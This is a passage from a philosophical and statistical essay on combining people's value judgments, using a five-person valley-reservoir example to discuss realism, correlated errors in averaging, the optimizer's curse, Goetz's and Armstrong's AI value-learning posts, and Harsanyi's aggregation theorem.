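Given these replies, the link between anti-realism and compromise is much weaker than the simple thesis implies. People usually have reason to compromise when they need a joint decision, have similar amounts at stake and have run out of arguments. This seems as true of moral disagreements as of disagreements about how to spend an afternoon. Realism makes some difference, since a realist with good grounds for confidence can say that the other person is wrong about a fact that doesn't depend on either of them. A simple subjectivist can't say this, so she has one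 fewer reason to refuse to compromise, though she may have others, such as the interests of people who aren't present.

### Where a duty to be fair could come from

If people ought to compromise, it isn't because there is no true value. "All five should have an equal say" is a moral claim, and an anti-realist has to treat it like any other. An error theorist must reject it. A simple subjectivist takes it to report a preference for equal influence, which some people don't have. A relativist will say that it is true by the standards of an egalitarian society and false by those of a strict hierarchy. An expressivist can assert it sincerely, but her reason for acting on it is her commitment to fairness, which her theory of moral language doesn't supply.

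Suppose P2 wants the reservoir, has the power to get it built, and doesn't care about fairness. Convincing P2 that none of the plans has a true value wouldn't give P2 a reason to make concessions. It might even remove one, if P2 had believed that overriding P4 was objectively wrong. The bargaining calculation from the discussion of May wouldn't change either. If P2 has a 90% chance of success, insisting on the reservoir has an expected value of 8.4 on P2's scale, compared with 6 for the weir. Bargaining gives people influence only to the extent that they can block what others want.

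An anti-realist who cares about fairness can defend averaging as a compromise, but she has to argue for fairness as she would for any of her other values. She also has to say which interests give people a legitimate claim to be counted.

Constructivists try to provide the missing support by arguing that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, rather than something the procedure helps us find. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls illustrates the idea with gambling. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money is fair whatever it is, because no independent standard determines who should have won. A criminal trial, by contrast, should convict defendants only if they are guilty, and even a properly conducted trial can get this wrong.

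If averaging the panel's interests is a fair procedure in the same way as the bets, the reservoir is the right plan because it has the highest average, and 6.2 isn't an estimate of anything. The panel can still make mistakes in applying the procedure, for example if someone adds up a column wrongly or P1 exaggerates. But it can't follow the procedure correctly and choose the wrong plan.

Constructivists then have to show which procedure is fair. If we add up the five people's interests, the reservoir wins, but if we add up the square roots of those interests, the weir does. A lottery might select the untouched valley. Each of these methods treats the five people alike in some sense. If one method is the fairest, at least one moral claim is true before anyone carries out the procedure. Constructivists could accept this and apply their theory only to narrower questions, such as what to build.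 Or they could use another procedure to choose between the methods, but then they would have to show that this procedure is fair too.

Street, who defends constructivism in later work, starts instead from the values each person already has and asks what follows from them, which avoids the regress. But a person who values hierarchy and a person who values equality may then reach different conclusions about which procedure to use, and there may be no procedure that the whole group accepts.

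Constructivism can also support estimation. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Nobody can put people in that position, so we have to work out what they would choose, and we may be wrong. The panel members could each judge how acceptable the valley's residents would find each plan under similar conditions. They would then be estimating the same quantity, even though its value depends on a procedure, and averaging their scores could give a more accurate estimate.

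### Learning values and defining them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction about methods for working out what humans value. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot is currently between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which we think has a definite answer even though we may never find it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. We already know the relevant facts. Diego Maradona scored one of Argentina's goals with his hand, the referee allowed it, and Argentina went through to the semi-final. Whether Argentina properly won depends on whether we define winning by the official verdict or by the rules.

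Armstrong says that researchers often claim to have a procedure P for finding a person's true reward R, the function that correctly scores outcomes by that person's values. In most cases, he thinks, they have only described a procedure that produces some function, without showing that a true R exists. When P gives strange results, researchers who believe in R will try to make P converge on it, while those who regard P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one for their purpose. In the football case, the second group would ask whether they can accept a definition of victory that allows the referee to conceal a foul.

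Whether the reservoir would flood P4's house is like the question about the teapot, but what the valley as a whole wants is more like the question about the match. The mean and the majority vote are two ways of defining the group's preference, so once we know what each resident wants, more data won't show that either is the true one.

P4's fully informed preference is harder to classify. Suppose P4 would score the reservoir 3 after reading the rainfall records and then talking to the neighbours, but 6 after doing so in the opposite order. Full information then doesn't determine a single score, and whoever chooses the order partly defines P4's values. This is a problem for Miller's theorem, which assumes that each voter has exactly one true interest, and for any subjectivist who wants to treat ideal scores as facts we can estimate.

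Armstrong thinks we should focus on P even if moral realists are right, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of R and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. The last claim seems too strong as a general rule, since people improved thermometers long before physicists could explain what temperature was. But they could test a thermometer in melting ice, and an organiser who averages moral scores has few such fixed points.

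## Averaging to estimate one true value

Suppose each plan for the valley has a true value, and all five people were trying to estimate it. Their average could still be far from the true value, because averaging helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes.

### Shared error and noise

We can divide the error in each score into two parts:

vᵢ(x) = v\*(x) + b(x) + eᵢ(x).

Here b(x) is the *shared error* about plan x, which is the same for everyone, and eᵢ(x) is the *noise*, which varies independently from person to person and averages zero. Noise includes lasting mistakes that only one person makes, as well as passing slips. Asking P5 again won't correct P5's misreading of the map, but averaging P5's score with other people's will dilute its effect.

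Let s be the standard deviation of one person's total error, and r the correlation between two people's errors. (We treat the shared error as random too, since we don't know its direction or size.) In this model, r is the fraction of s² that comes from shared error. When we average n scores, the shared error adds rs² to the variance of the mean, and the noise adds (1 − r)s²/n. Together they come to

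Var(mean) = (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r).

If s is 2 points, the mean has these standard deviations:

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.10 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 25 people's estimates is about as accurate as averaging three independent ones, and adding more people can never make the average more accurate than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent estimates would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found in general that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

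The problem can't be detected from the scores, because their spread around their own mean reflects only the noise, which has a variance of (1 − r)s², or 2.8 in this example. An organiser who assumed that the 25 scores were independent would calculate a standard deviation of √(2.8/25), or 0.33, for the mean, when the correct figure is 1.15. As r rises, the scores agree more closely, so the organiser becomes more confident even though the estimate gets worse.

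In the valley, all five people gave the weir a 6, so the usual formula would put the uncertainty of that average at zero. The same formula gives the reservoir's average a standard deviation of about 1.6, eight times the reservoir's lead over the weir. Even without any shared error, then, the panel's scores are very weak evidence that the reservoir is the better plan.

Shared error changes the ranking only if it differs between plans. For example, if everyone reads a newspaper that exaggerates the rainfall, the reservoir gains an undeserved advantage. Shared training, a discussion before scoring, or the evolutionary influences that Street describes could have a similar effect.

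The organiser could test for shared error by asking the panel questions with known answers, such as how much rain fell in each of the last ten years, and seeing whether people tend to err in the same direction. Questions about basic values have no known answers to check against, but the organiser could still recruit a second panel that relies on different sources. If the two averages differ by more than noise can explain, at least one panel has a shared error.

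### An identity that holds for any number

Whatever the errors are like, the mean has one guaranteed advantage:

squared error of the mean = mean squared error of the scores − variance of the scores.

Suppose the reservoir's true value is 5. The five scores have errors of 4, 4, 3, −4 and −1, so their average squared error is 11.6. The mean score of 6.2 has an error of 1.2 and a squared error of 1.44, which equals the average squared error minus the variance of the scores (11.6 − 10.16). Because a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error can't exceed the average of the individual squared errors. It can exceed some of them, though, and here P5's score of 4 is closer to the true value than the mean is.

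This may look like proof that groups are good at finding the truth. But Pivato, who credits the result to the seventeenth-century scientist Christiaan Huygens, gives it for any number t:

average of (vᵢ − t)² = (v̄ − t)² + average of (vᵢ − v̄)²,

where v̄ is the mean of the scores. It is pure algebra, and t doesn't have to be a true value. If P4 happens to own five sheep, the panel's scores for the reservoir have a mean squared error of 11.6 as estimates of P4's flock, and their mean again has a squared error of only 1.44. The identity therefore can't show that there is a true value, or that anyone was trying to state it.

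### Weighting people by reliability

If people's errors are independent but differ in accuracy, the average has the smallest variance when each person's weight is proportional to 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the standard deviation of that person's error. Suppose P2 is a hydrologist with a standard deviation of 1, while everyone else's is 2. P2 then has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/8 each. The weighted averages are 7.25 for the reservoir, 6.00 for the weir and 4.25 for no building. If P4 were the hydrologist instead, the averages would be 4.25, 6.00 and 6.50, and no building would have the highest estimated value.

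The organiser may not know who is more reliable, and a wrong guess can make the average less precise. The new weights reduce the standard deviation of the average from 0.82 to 0.71 if P2 is twice as precise as the others, but increase it from 0.89 to 1.12 if P2 is no better than they are. To minimise the expected variance, the organiser should use the unequal weights only if P2 is more than about 70% likely to be twice as precise.

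Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, study what kinds of information can justify unequal weights. They argue that a rule for "collective estimation" should treat everyone equally if only the votes are known. They then suppose we also know how much experience each voter has. In their model, voters have seen different numbers of independent trials of each option, and each voter's score for an option is the average result of the trials they saw. A voter who has seen four times as many trials as another should have four times the weight. But if voters only say which of two options they prefer, that voter should have twice the weight.

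When people compare two options, the weight each person should have also depends on how their experience is divided between the two. Under Pitis and Zhang's formula, if results vary equally for both kinds of project, someone who has studied five reservoirs and five weirs should have nearly three times the weight of someone who has studied nine reservoirs and one weir. The second person knows a lot about reservoirs but little about how they compare with weirs.

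### When three people rely on one source

P1, P2 and P3 gave very similar scores. Suppose we learn that all three took their rainfall figures from the same consultant's report, and we estimate the correlation between their errors at 0.9. P4 and P5 worked independently, and the errors of all five have the same standard deviation, s.

The mean of the first three scores has a variance of (s²/3)(1 + 2 × 0.9), or 0.93s², so these three people together are barely more informative than one. Weighting by the inverse of the variance, we give them a combined weight of 0.349, and give P4 and P5 0.326 each. For the reservoir, the first three scores average 8.67, so the estimate is

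0.349 × 8.67 + 0.326 × 1 + 0.326 × 4 = 4.65.

The same calculation for the other plans reverses the original ranking:

| | A: reservoir | B: small weir | C: no building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | **6.20** | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Allowing for the common source | 4.65 | 6.00 | **6.47** |

With the scores unchanged, the result depends only on how far we think the first three people's errors overlap. The reservoir wins if r is below about 0.07, the weir if r is between 0.07 and 0.5, and building nothing if r is above 0.5. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, a paper on pooling experts' forecasts, also finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

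finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence between the sources.

Overlapping errors can even put the best estimate outside the range of the scores. Suppose P1's errors have a standard deviation of 1, P2's have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The weights that minimise the variance are about 1.57 for P1 and −0.57 for P2, so if P1 scores a plan 9 and P2 scores it 10, the estimate is about 8.4. P2 probably makes the same mistake as P1 on a larger scale, so P2's higher score suggests that both scores are too high. Few organisers know the correlation well enough to rely on such a calculation.

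Similar scores don't prove that people used the same source. Three careful people who worked separately would also agree if they were all nearly right, and giving their scores less weight because they agreed would penalise accuracy. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats shared information as a reason for dependence between experts. The organiser needs to ask people where their information came from, and can do so before seeing any scores.

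### Extreme scores

The mean is the best estimate when noise is bell-shaped, with very large errors rare. If large errors are more common, the median, or middle score, may be better. Pivato derives the median from a model in which each additional point of error reduces the probability by the same factor. In a large sample, the median has half the variance of the mean under this model, but about 57% more variance than the mean when noise is bell-shaped.

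In the valley, the median scores are 8 for the reservoir, 6 for the weir and 3 for no building. P4's score of 1 for the reservoir has the same effect on the median as a 7 would. This protects the estimate if P4 made a careless mistake, but it wastes information if P4 is the only person who checked the plans properly. The median doesn't protect the estimate if the consultant's report is wrong, because the middle scorer on the plans that divide the panel is always one of the three people who used the report.

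Pivato also warns about using the median on scales with fixed ends. If a plan's true value is 10 out of 10, noise can only lower its scores, so the median will tend to be too low. He shows that the median is the most probable true value on such a scale only if we strongly expected a value near the middle before seeing the scores, and that this expectation has to be stronger the more people we ask.

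The ends of the scale do limit the damage one person can cause. On a panel of five, changing one score from 0 to 10 moves the mean by only two points. Without a limit, one function could determine the result. *Value Stability and Aggregation* (jimrandomh, 2011) illustrates this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that gains so much happiness from consuming others that a rule for maximising total happiness would sacrifice everyone to it. The post is about designing goals for AI systems, where a designer might build a value function by adding up many parts. If one part mistakenly produces enormous numbers, it determines the total.

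jimrandomh considers giving each part a veto, but this fails when every option is objectionable in some way. Another suggestion is to add the parts only while their values stay within a normal range, and to ask people for clarification outside it. Several commenters objected that the monster isn't a mistake at all. If total happiness is what matters and the monster really is that happy, the rule works as intended. The objection seems right about Nozick's case, but a designer would still need a way to deal with numbers that are wrong.

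One commenter, Will_Sawin, defended addition because a total calculated any other way would rank gambles differently from its own parts. jimrandomh accepted that this was a real drawback, but thought it a smaller problem than letting one broken part dominate the total. Will_Sawin then suggested correcting each number before adding it. If parts sometimes break, an enormous number probably comes from a fault, so our estimate of the true value should be far from it. A moderate number is probably about right and needs little correction.

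For example, suppose that true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary reports have a standard error of 1, but one report in a hundred is faulty and has a standard error of 100. Under Bayes' rule, a report of 9 gives an estimate of 8.2, and a report of 12 gives 10.4. A report of 15 is more likely to be faulty than not, so the estimate falls to 6.3. A report of 400 gives about 5.2, slightly above the 5 we would have guessed without it.

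This largely reconciles the two positions. We can still add value linearly, because the correction applies to our evidence about each value and not to the value itself. But the correction depends on how often we expect faults, and it will also discount a correct report of something exceptional.

### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem applies the same reasoning to majority votes. If each voter is right 60% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority is right about 68% of the time with five voters, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32%, 15% and 2% of the time.

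Dependence weakens the result here too. If P1, P2 and P3 always vote the same way because they rely on one source, they decide every vote. The panel is then right 60% of the time, the same as a single member.

Misleading evidence has a similar effect in much larger groups. Suppose that in 80% of decisions the available evidence is good, and each voter is right with a probability of 0.7. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and that probability falls to 0.3. Each voter is right 62% of the time overall. But even if the votes on each decision are independent, a very large electorate will be right in nearly all of the first group and wrong in nearly all of the second, so its accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%. Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a version of the jury theorem with this kind of ceiling.

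When voters differ in accuracy, a weighted vote gives the most likely answer. For two options, Pivato's model implies a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) for a voter who is right with probability p. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time, so they should outvote five such people but not six.

When independent, equally accurate voters choose between two options, majority voting is a *maximum likelihood estimator*, a method that chooses the answer under which the observed data would have been most probable. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) explains this using the same reasoning as Young's example of a 55 to 45 vote.

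With more than two options, different patterns of error support different rules. Pivato's paper includes these:

| Rule | Errors that make it the best guess |
|---|---|
| Plurality: most first places wins | Voters are most likely to name the best option, and equally likely to name any of the others |
| Approval: most approvals wins | Voters approve the best option with a probability above one half, and toss a coin for each of the others |
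| Borda count: most pairwise wins in total | Voters place the best option above each rival with the same probability, above one half, and order the rivals at random |
| Kemeny: the ranking that matches the most pairwise judgments | Voters judge every pair correctly with the same probability, above one half |

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule can be justified as a maximum likelihood rule for some model of how votes are generated. They also give a test for ruling out such a justification when votes are independent. A rule fails if it picks an option in each of two batches of ballots but not when the batches are merged. The probability of the merged ballots is the product of the two batches' probabilities, so an option that makes each batch as probable as possible does the same for the merged ballots.

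The single transferable vote fails this test. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, four voters rank the options a, b, c, six rank them b, a, c, and three rank them c, a, b. Option c is eliminated first, its three votes pass to a, and a wins by 7 to 6. Option a also wins a second batch of 13 ballots that is identical except that b and c are exchanged. When the batches are merged, a has 8 first places while b and c have 9 each, so a is eliminated first. If voters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern, no such pattern can make this rule's winner the best guess, although one such pattern can justify the full ranking it produces.

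The option most likely to be better isn't always the best choice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the reservoir is one point better than the weir and a 40% chance that it is five points worse. The reservoir is probably the better plan, but choosing it over the weir loses 1.4 points on average. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, therefore propose specifying how bad each possible mistake would be and choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. The two rules they derive this way can reject an option that most voters rank first. That may be acceptable in an estimate, but the voters would need an explanation.

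### Choosing the highest estimate

An organiser who picks the plan with the highest average should expect its true value to be lower than that average, even if none of the estimates is biased. Overestimated plans are more likely to come first, so the winner's average is usually too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* considers several options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates will be 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty about 2. If the three plans for the valley were equally good, and five judges made independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winning plan's mean score would be about 0.76 points too high on average.

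The effect is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, measured in standard deviations of the estimates:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
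| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper understated the disappointment at a gap of 1 as 0.22 because of a simulation error. The curse therefore fades more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported.

Their remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. This lowers high estimates. If every option has the same prior and equally precise estimates, the ranking stays the same and the organiser only learns to expect less. But if some estimates are less precise than others, the choice can change.

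A comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* demonstrates this with ten boxes of coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels include random errors of up to 19 in either direction. When the commenter generated the errors, five of the nine labels were above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have gotten 45 coins instead of 50.

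The reservoir might resemble the box marked 60. Suppose we expect plans of this kind to have true values around 5, with a variance of 4, and that the error variance is 2.5 for the reservoir's average and 0.1 for the weir's. The corrected estimates are then 5.74 for the reservoir and 5.98 for the weir, so the weir ranks higher. If we had expected values around 7, the estimates would be 6.51 and 6.02, and the reservoir would rank higher. The small variance for the weir is also questionable, since five identical scores could all contain the same error.

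*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when the options were selected for their high scores. One alternative is a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a retrospective blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both used hierarchical methods. Hierarchical methods need a reasonable number of comparable options, and three plans for one valley are too few.

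### Does averaging make values less coherent?

A different objection is that averaging people's values produces a set of values worse than any real person's. Phil Goetz argued for this in 2010, in response to suggestions that a powerful AI system should act on an average of human values. His model represents a person by how strongly they hold each of several values, from 0 to 1. Each pair of values i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the two values tend to recommend the same actions and negative if they recommend opposite ones. A person's internal conflict is

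IC = −Σ wᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where vᵢ is the strength of value i and the sum runs over all pairs.

Suppose the only values are livelihoods and wilderness, and they always conflict, so w is −1. One person holds livelihoods at 1 and wilderness at 0, and another does the opposite. Neither person has any internal conflict. In their average, both values are at 1/2 and the internal conflict is 1/4.

To generalise this, Goetz imagines a person assembled by taking the strength of each value from a randomly chosen member of the group. He shows that this person's expected conflict equals that of the group's average. He then assumes that real people have less conflict than random mixtures, because evolution or reflection has made their values fit together, so the average has more conflict than real people typically do.

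The algebra is correct. The difference between the average's conflict and people's mean conflict is Σ wᵢⱼCov(vᵢ, vⱼ), where the covariance measures whether people who hold one value strongly also tend to hold the other strongly. The difference is positive if people mostly combine values that support each other. Goetz acknowledges that the argument fails if we can describe people by underlying values that are uncorrelated, since the covariances are then zero.

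He also argues that an averaged system would be unstable. Suppose there are three values, A, B and C, where B supports both others but A and C conflict. The weights are 1 for AB, 1 for BC and −1 for AC. One person holds the values at strengths 0, 1 and 1, and another at 1, 1 and 0, so both have a conflict score of −1. Their average, with strengths 1/2, 1 and 1/2, has more conflict, with a score of −0.75. Raising A to 1 brings the score back to −1, so an agent that tried to reduce its internal conflict would move away from the average.

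Commenters questioned whether less conflict is better. One pointed out that a shopper may want a loaf of bread to be both large and cheap. These wishes conflict, but that is no reason to give up either. Another observed that an agent that cared only about making paperclips would be highly consistent. A third considered the abortion dispute, where averaging turns a conflict between two groups into a conflict within one set of values. The resulting values are less consistent, but they include considerations that each group may have neglected, and the groups' own consistency may partly come from biases such as the halo effect.

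Goetz's formula measures coherence, not accuracy, which is the main difficulty in using it for estimation. If the correct strength is 1/2 each for livelihoods and wilderness, then both people in the two-value example are wrong and their average is exactly right, even though only the average has any internal conflict. Low conflict would be evidence of accuracy only if whatever removed the conflict also tended to remove mistakes. Careful reflection might do that, but ignoring one side of a question reduces conflict just as well.

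Goetz discusses machine learning as a case where averaging works, since combining the predictions of several models often gives better results than using any one of them. He explains that the models all have the same goal, so combining them is like asking many people with the same values which action to take. People trying to state one true value are in a similar position, but his argument is about people whose values differ.

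## Averaging to reach a fair compromise

Now suppose the valley scores are accurate reports of the five people's interests, and that all five accept that each of them has an equal claim to be counted. Neither realism nor anti-realism implies that commitment by itself. The five people still need a rule for making a choice from their fifteen scores. The best-known argument for adding or averaging the scores is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

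### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as an even chance of the reservoir or no building. In its modern form it has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of prospects fits expected utility theory. We can give every outcome a number so that the better prospect for that person is always the one with the higher probability-weighted average.
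2. The group's ranking of prospects also fits expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for someone, the group ranks it higher.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) plus a constant, where every weight can be positive. Harsanyi's original version of the third premise was weaker and allowed negative weights.

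*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs little mathematics. In the proof, Ann and Bob are sharing out fruit. Both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Let G(a, s) be the group's utility when Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry, with G(0, 0) = 0.

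Compare two ways of using a coin. In the first, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his, and the other person gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances under both arrangements, so by the third premise the group must rank them equally:

½G(a, s) + ½G(0, 0) = ½G(a, 0) + ½G(0, s).

Therefore G(a, s) = G(a, 0) + G(0, s). For Ann, an apple is as good as a probability a of a banana and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, the group has to agree with her, so G(a, 0) is a times G(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob. Writing w for G(1, 0) and v for G(0, 1), we get

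G(a, s) = wa + vs.

Any rule that isn't a weighted sum violates one of the premises. Suppose two people would score 10 and 1 under plan X, 1 and 10 under plan Y, and 4 each under plan Z. A group that cares only about the lowest score ranks Z first. But both people would rather toss a coin between X and Y, which gives each an expected score of 5.5. If the group insists on Z, it overrides a unanimous preference. If it allows the toss, it will want to switch to Z however the coin lands. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system acting for a whole population and concludes that such a system should maximise some weighted sum.

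The same example shows why some people reject the second premise. X, Y and the coin toss all have an expected total of 11, so a group that adds up scores has no reason to toss the coin rather than choose X. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer, because it gives both people a chance.

The third premise is doubtful when people agree for incompatible reasons. P1 might support the reservoir because he or she expects heavy rain to fill it, while P4 supports it because he or she expects the rain to fail, the house to stay dry and the builders to pay compensation anyway, so at least one of them is wrong. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve deference but their beliefs about facts don't. A group that accepts this argument should agree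 on the rainfall before it treats unanimity as decisive.

### Weights and comparisons between people

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A group that gave P1 a weight of 0.96 and everyone else 0.01 would satisfy all three premises.

In the valley, we couldn't work out the weights from a complete list of the group's preferences, because P2 and P5 have exactly opposed interests. If everyone starts with a weight of 1 and we add 2 to P2's weight and 3 to P5's, every plan gains 30 points, so the ranking of plans and of gambles between them stays the same. According to *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024), the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two prospects that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. Three plans are too few to satisfy this condition for five people.

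Equal weights also mean nothing until people's utilities have a common unit, which their separate rankings of prospects don't provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kenneth Arrow thought comparing different people's utilities has no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that someone ranking policies by how desirable they are for society may be justified in using measures of welfare that can be compared between people, and may even need them.

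Karni and Weymark obtain equal weights by making a further moral assumption. They rescale each person's utilities by the zero-one rule described earlier, and require the group to be indifferent whenever two people have opposed preferences of equal strength on this scale and nobody else cares. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this requirement implies that the group should add up the rescaled utilities.

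P2 and P5 are such a pair. On the original scale, P2 gains 6 points if the valley gets the reservoir instead of no building, while P5 loses 4, so P2's interest is greater. On the rescaled version, P2 gains 1 and P5 loses 1, so the two cancel out. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that rescaling treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. That assumption may be fair when nobody can measure the difference, but it is hard to defend if P5 plainly has less at stake.

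### Does the sum measure welfare?

In the 1970s, Sen raised a different objection to Harsanyi, which John Weymark later formalised. The numbers in the theorem represent people's rankings of gambles, and nothing in the premises shows that they measure how well off people are.

If P4's scores of 1, 6 and 9 are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, P4 considers the weir exactly as good as a 62.5% chance of no building and a 37.5% chance of the reservoir. But P4's welfare under the weir might be only 5, midway between the other two plans, and the score might be a point higher only because P4 dislikes risk.

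To show how much this matters, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suppose that a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people each have a welfare of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is only about 3.16, although total welfare is the same. Harsanyi's premises are then compatible with prioritarians' extra concern for people who are worse off. The theorem implies that a group that accepts its premises and treats people impartially must be as cautious about inequality between people as each person should be about risks to their own welfare.

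To get from the theorem to the classical utilitarian sum, we need to assume that people should be neutral about such risks. A person with moderate welfare would then have no reason to refuse an even gamble between doubling it and losing it all. That seems implausible at first, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest it may be the least arbitrary attitude if everyone must have the same one.

Greaves defends Harsanyi and calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that there may have been no definite quantity of welfare for his numbers to misrepresent. If one box is "twice the size" of another, it could have twice the height, twice the side area or twice the volume. Utilitarians before the 1940s left a similar ambiguity when they talked about amounts of welfare, and Harsanyi was free to settle it by using gambles.

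If Greaves is right, Harsanyi made no mistake, but the panel still has to choose a measure. A measure based on gambles will give a cautious person a higher score for a safe middle option. Only one point separates the reservoir and the weir, so a different score from one person could change the result. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the panel's marks out of ten only if those marks also represent how people rank gambles. The organiser could check this by asking P4 what chance of keeping the valley untouched would be as good as getting the weir for certain.

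### Four rules for one valley

The sum isn't the only way to treat five people alike. Here are the results of four rules, with each winner in bold:

| Rule | A: reservoir | B: small weir | C: no building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | **31** | 30 | 25 |
| Sum after rescaling from 0 to 1 | **3.00** | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Nash product, with a fallback of 0 | 2592 | **7776** | 1296 |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 1 | **6** | 2 |

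Adding the scores expresses the idea that a benefit matters equally whoever receives it. Harsanyi supported this with a second argument, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being any member of the group. In the valley, such an observer would expect a score of 6.2 from the reservoir and 6.0 from the weir, and would therefore choose the reservoir if the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. P4 can reasonably reply that nobody in the valley faces that gamble, because P4 already knows who will lose the house.

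The reservoir's supporters might answer P4 by offering compensation. Compared with the weir, the reservoir gives P1, P2 and P3 a combined gain of 8 points and P4 and P5 a combined loss of 7. If the winners can make up the losses, for example by paying for a new house, everyone could do at least as well as with the weir. Without compensation, deciding by the sum seems easier to accept when a group makes many decisions and different people lose each time.

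Rescaling gives everyone the same range of influence, from 0 to 1. But the ranges depend on which plans are on the list, so whoever writes the list can influence the result. Suppose someone adds a plan to turn the farmland into a marsh, which P1, P2 and P3 score 0 and P4 and P5 score 5. The marsh has no chance of winning, but it widens the ranges of P1, P2 and P3, which moves their rescaled scores for the weir closer to those for their best outcome. The rescaled totals become 3.00 for the reservoir and 3.21 for the weir, so the weir wins.

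The mathematician John Nash proposed the product rule in 1950 for two people who are bargaining. It multiplies everyone's gains over a fallback, the result if they fail to agree:

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where dᵢ is person i's score for the fallback. The rule expresses fairness as proportional gain. Doubling one person's gain matters as much as doubling another's, so raising P4 from 1 to 2 would balance cutting P3 from 8 to 4. We also don't need a common unit, because doubling all of P4's scores, including the fallback, doubles the product for every plan.

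The choice of fallback needs defending, though. A fallback of 0 for everyone means that failing to agree would be worse for each person than any of the three plans. If failing to agree means that nobody builds anything, the fallback is plan C. P4 and P5 would then lose from either project, so no agreement could benefit everyone and the valley would stay as it is. A terrible fallback also reduces a person's influence. If P4's fallback falls below −4 while everyone else's stays at 0, the reservoir has the highest product, because P4 gains a lot from any agreement. This may be how a desperate person bargains, but it is a poor account of what P4 deserves.

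Maximin selects the plan under which the worst-off person does best. Rawls used it to choose the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a weir goes beyond his purpose. Maximin requires us to compare people's levels of welfare, whereas summing requires us to compare their gains. If P4's true scores were five points lower for every plan, the sums would rank the plans in the same order, but maximin would select the plan not to build instead.

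Maximin also ranks plans only by how the worst-off person fares. Under this rule, a plan that gives all five people a 3 beats one that gives four of them a 9 and the fifth a 2. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that Rawls's theory discriminates against the "legitimate human needs" of anyone who is fortunate in any way, such as people in reasonably good health. The objection is strong when the worst-off person gains very little and others lose a lot. But in the valley, P4 scores 5 points higher with the weir than with the reservoir, so even someone who rejects maximin could see the appeal of its result.

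### Which interests are legitimate?

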